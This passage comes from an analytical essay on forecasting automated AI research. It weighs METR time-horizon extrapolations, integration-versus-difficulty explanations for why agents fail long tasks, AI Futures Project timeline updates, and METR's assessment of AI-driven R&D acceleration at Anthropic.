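If the engineering was adequate, the rejections cannot be mainly due to steps that were too hard to program or to a build-up of coding errors. Poor judgement is the most natural explanation, since a researcher has to decide which experiments would answer the question and how strong a conclusion they support. But poor integration could also lead to rejection. An agent may understand the question at the start and then, over many experiments, drift towards a slightly different one that is easier to answer. Its programs would all run correctly, but the final paper would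 not answer the original question.

Asking the authors to review the agents' plans before any experiments began would help show whether the agents failed at planning or later. If the authors rejected a plan, the agent's judgement was poor from the start. If they approved the plan but rejected the paper, the agent either strayed from the plan or misread its results. Giving the finished results to a fresh agent to write up would show which. Two projects is a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question themselves may be unusually hard to satisfy. Using reviewers who didn't know whether a person or an agent had done the work would be a fairer test.

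## What each reading implies for forecasts of automated AI research

The simplest way to forecast automated AI research is to extend METR's trend line. METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is 16 hours, and the doubling time reported for the November update is 3.6 months. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would reach a month of full-time work, which METR counts as 167 hours, after about 3.4 doublings, or 12 months. It would reach a work-year of 2,000 hours after about seven doublings, or 25 months. Counting from May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, the horizon would reach a work-month around May 2027 and a work-year around June 2028.

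The table shows how far those dates move with other starting points and other doubling times.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Until a work-month | Until a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 3.6 months | 12 months | 25 months |
| 16 hours | 7 months (close to the original trend) | 24 months | 49 months |
| 37 hours (2.3 times longer) | 3.6 months | 8 months | 21 months |
| 7 hours (2.3 times shorter) | 3.6 months | 17 months | 29 months |
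| 4 hours (the 80% horizon) | 3.6 months | 19 months | 32 months |
| 2.2 hours (OpenAI's internal jobs) | 5 months | 31 months | 49 months |

The largest shift that ErnestScribbler found from errors in human times, a factor of 2.3, moves the dates by only about four months either way, whereas a slower doubling time can add a year or two. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper, wrote the note on the measure's limits nine months after the paper came out. At that time he still stood by the paper's forecast of a one-month horizon in 2030, which assumed a doubling every six to seven months.

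In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. It solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's collection estimated to take people more than eight hours, but only four of them reliably. By March, Cotra was guessing more than 100 hours by the end of the year, though she doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to check. Extrapolating the trend gives about 70 hours at the end of December, so she expected somewhat faster growth.

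All these dates assume that the kind of task stays the same. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to verify than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be about four times longer. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 20 equals nearly 16 months of progress, so the horizon on these tasks may already exceed a work-month. For typical jobs inside AI companies, the same post estimates a horizon two to three times shorter than METR's.

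The dates also assume that the chosen success rate is good enough. An employer who needs 80% instead of 50% has to wait another seven months, or longer if the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon, as it seems to have done on OpenAI's internal jobs.

Finally, the extrapolation equates finishing long tasks with doing research. Every task in METR's collection is self-contained, but as Kwa points out, most work that takes people months involves other people. He says a three-year horizon could mean that the AI can replace someone on a three-year project who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job without any feedback. METR has no tasks in which an agent works back and forth with a person, so its data can't show which meaning is right. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs half as many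 interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that take more human work to fix.

### If agents are limited by holding the work together

People who think integration is the limit can argue for very early or very late dates. Those who argue for early dates treat integration as one general skill. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect time horizons to start growing faster than exponentially for this reason. They think an AI with the planning and error-correction skills to finish a task of several weeks should also be able to finish one of several months, because the longer task needs the same skills.

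METR's note contains a related argument. An AI that could do everything skilled people can do would have an infinite time horizon, because there would be no task length at which it started to fail more often than not. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever exists, its predecessors' horizons must at some point have grown faster than steady doubling.

If the next doubling of the time horizon takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 3.6, 3.24, 2.92 months and so on. Infinitely many of them add up to only 3.6/0.1 = 36 months. The table compares this with steady doubling and with doublings that get slower, starting from 16 hours.

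| Each doubling takes | Until a work-month | Until a work-year | Until any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 14 months | 34 months | never |
| As long as the last | 12 months | 25 months | never |
| 10% less time than the last | 11 months | 19 months | 36 months |

These three futures reach a work-month within three months of each other and diverge later, so most of the data that could distinguish them will arrive after the forecast has stopped being useful. Past data don't distinguish them either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared straight-line and hyperbolic trends (a hyperbola rises to infinity at a fixed date) on four measures of capability, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, a single change of method that doesn't show that each further doubling will be easier than the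 last.

The argument about the end point also depends on what "everything that skilled people can do" means. For a 50% horizon to be infinite, the hazard rate summed over the whole task must stay below 0.69 however long the task gets. If the hazard rate declines as in Hamilton's fits, the sum grows more slowly but still without limit, so the horizon is finite. People don't have an infinite horizon by this measure either. Kwa says the professionals in METR's study often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so their measured horizon of about 1.5 hours is probably too low, but an AI that merely matched METR's contractors would still have a finite horizon. An AI with an infinite horizon would have to catch nearly all of its own serious mistakes.

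If integration is the limit, it may also be possible to work around it. Cotra observes that human work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Debugging one failing test can't be divided, because each action depends on everything before it. A one-day job, such as writing a simple browser game, splits into parts that keep interfering with one another. A month-long project splits fairly well, and people nearly always break a project of several years into milestones for different teams. She suspects that most software projects of many person-months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size. Some copies would divide the work and others would do the pieces, and with good records, no copy would need to understand the whole project.

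A work-year contains 25 pieces of 80 hours. For all 25 to succeed half the time, each must succeed about 97% of the time, but an agent with an 80-hour 50% horizon succeeds only about half the time. It could reach 97% by retrying if something reliably told good work from bad. Suppose the agent succeeds on half its attempts and repeats each piece until a check accepts it. If the check never rejects good work, it must catch about 97% of the bad attempts for the whole project to succeed half the time. Each piece would then take only about two attempts. Voting on every step filtered out errors in a similar way in the million-move Tower of Hanoi run. Thorough software tests may provide such a check, but nothing comparable exists for choosing a research direction.

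Cotra thinks the extreme version "*probably* won't fully work", since people on a project benefit from an understanding of the bigger picture that nobody writes down. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers could complete without that understanding might itself be a two-month task. But she expects it to work surprisingly well for many software projects, because AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more documentation than any human team would.

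People may learn some of what they understand about a project only by working on it. An afternoon reading design documents would not have closed the gap between the outside contractors and the maintainers of METR's own code. Someone who joins a year-long project starts as a newcomer and is something like a maintainer by the end, but an agent that keeps only notes between sessions may stay a newcomer throughout. If so, integration over a year requires agents that learn during a task, and the date of automated AI research depends on when somebody works out how to build them. Past doublings of the time horizon are poor evidence about when that will happen, since none of METR's tasks requires prior knowledge of the project.

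### If agents are limited by hard steps

Component difficulty also supports both fast and slow forecasts. In the slow forecast, each increase in task length brings a kind of step that shorter tasks don't have. A year of research usually requires a new idea, which a day of machine-learning engineering rarely does. Cotra's possible example of a real year-long task is a mathematician who works on a hard conjecture for a year before a breakthrough. That work can't be split into shorter tasks, and becoming more careful on one-day tasks doesn't bring an AI closer to the breakthrough. The LessWrong essay that compared Shannon with Amundsen takes this view of difficulty in general, and Naam's complaint that real research is messier than benchmarks is a milder form of it.

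There is some evidence that doublings aren't equally hard. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Nobody knows how hard the doublings beyond 16 hours are, because METR's collections have had very few tasks of that length with measured human times.

The fast forecast is that the remaining steps are nearly within reach. METR's interviews at Anthropic support this somewhat. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez quotes one employee as saying the company was finding promising directions because people "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If trying an idea takes little enough time and compute, a researcher with mediocre taste and many attempts may do as well as one with excellent taste and few. This works for ideas that small experiments can test,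 but when a test takes a large training run, someone still has to choose which ideas to try.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, now takes the fast view. It models research taste as a quantity that rises over time. In the median run of its model, fitted to recent evidence, AI's taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. That fits poorly with OpenAI's researchers' report that people came up with nearly all the key ideas in recent models, although those models were built earlier.

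### How the AI Futures Project turned horizons into dates

The first milestone in the project's model is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters choose a time horizon that they think an automated coder would need, then estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an AI would need to reach that horizon. Finally, they project how fast effective compute will grow, including the effect of AI's help with AI research, and estimate when it will reach the required amount.

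Each stage contains a judgement that METR's data don't determine, such as the required horizon. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one year, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the recent pace. It also shortened the assumed doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months. These and other changes moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

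The model is most sensitive to the doubling difficulty growth factor, which describes how difficulty changes from one doubling to the next. According to Kwa, this one parameter can move the forecast for the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data on it. A rough calculation shows why the date can vary so much. Going from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about four hours to a work-year takes nine doublings. The calculation assumes that the first doubling takes 3.6 months, counting from May 2026, and that effective compute grows steadily.

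| Each doubling takes | An 80% horizon of one work-year arrives in |
|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | early 2028 |
| As long as the last | early 2029 |
| 10% longer than the last | mid-2030 |
| 30% longer than the last | late 2035 |

The choice of factor in this model depends on why a forecaster thinks agents fail. Someone who sees integration as one general skill will choose a factor that makes doublings easier, and someone who expects new obstacles at each length will choose one that makes them harder. With steady doublings, agents reach the horizon about half a year after Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028, so his forecast already relied on some source of acceleration.

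By August the project was looking for other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that using time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about whether growth will outpace an exponential. They proposed two replacements, company revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They preferred uplift. Because an uplift of 1 means no help, they subtract 1 and extrapolate how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, an uplift of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling and 3 after another.

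Measuring uplift, meaning how much an AI assistant raises an engineer's productivity, avoids having to convert time horizons into usefulness. But it doesn't show whether AI could do the work alone, because the engineer supplies whatever judgement and integration the assistant lacks.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The main evidence behind the most recent forecasts comes from METR but doesn't use time horizons. Between August and October 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The central result is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval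 of 1.5 to 2.8. The growth rate rose from about 15 points a year to 29.

METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds about individual bottlenecks several times as they learned more.

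Most of the public argument has been about the test scores. According to Rodriguez, Toby Ord objected that Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, he estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and fall to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because its models were less tuned to the tests.

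Defenders of the finding reply that the published scores are only part of METR's evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reports that this evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris raised this point against Ord. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to compare Anthropic with other companies. He expected to weaken METR's conclusion but ended up convinced of it.

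Outsiders can't resolve this, and both Anthropic and its critics accept that the redactions make the question harder to settle. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the report's conclusions but defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for its access. Cotra, who works at METR, agrees that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. Anthropic has since provided some evidence of its own. Its filing for a stock-market listing states that it has crossed its safety threshold, the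 point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, partly because of what it expects from its next models.

Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and only to a small extent by contributing independently. For the dispute about long tasks, this may matter more than the size of the speedup. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But people apparently still choose the problems and connect the results, so the speedup doesn't show that agents can integrate long projects or make research judgements alone.

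The speed-up was also uneven across subjects. By Rodriguez's account of METR's findings, AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't been improving much faster. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's because Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of the recent progress on Epoch's. If the doubling holds mainly for coding, it is good evidence about the steps agents already handle best.

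### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By their definition, this roughly means that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

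They converted METR's findings into an acceleration of 1.7 times due to AI alone. A speed of 1.9 times normal is a gain of 0.9, and 80% of that gain is about 0.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4%. The same calculation with Ord's 1.4 gives only about 1.3 for AI alone. That is the top of the range that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected for the year, before METR's report persuaded him that he had been seriously wrong.

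The table lists the methods behind the forecast and the date each gives for the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in productivity per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
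| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | 2027, if software progress can sustain itself |
| Keep only runs of the project's own model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

None of the first five methods extrapolates time horizons. The last keeps the parameter ranges of a model that the project originally built around time horizons, so horizons may still affect its results, but METR's Anthropic report affects them much more. Adding a second condition, that the AI-driven speed-up was 1.2 in May, makes the model's forecast dates later. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the biggest influence on their forecasts. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

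The December 2025 version, by contrast, relied mostly on time horizons. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier forecasts had, largely because the group had come to expect less speed-up from AI before that point. If METR is right about Anthropic, that expectation was wrong, and studying why agents fail long tasks would not have corrected it.

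Other forecasters haven't gone as far. Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely and expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

The newer methods face the same disagreement about component difficulty and integration. Extrapolating research taste in a straight line assumes that AI will keep getting better at choosing good experiments at the present rate. That may be true, but METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful in November. The productivity methods have a different problem because they measure people and AI together. An engineer who is 12 times as productive may be spending her whole day on the 8% of her old job that agents can't do. If her productivity quadruples, that part shrinks to 2% of her old job, but the company still needs her to do it.
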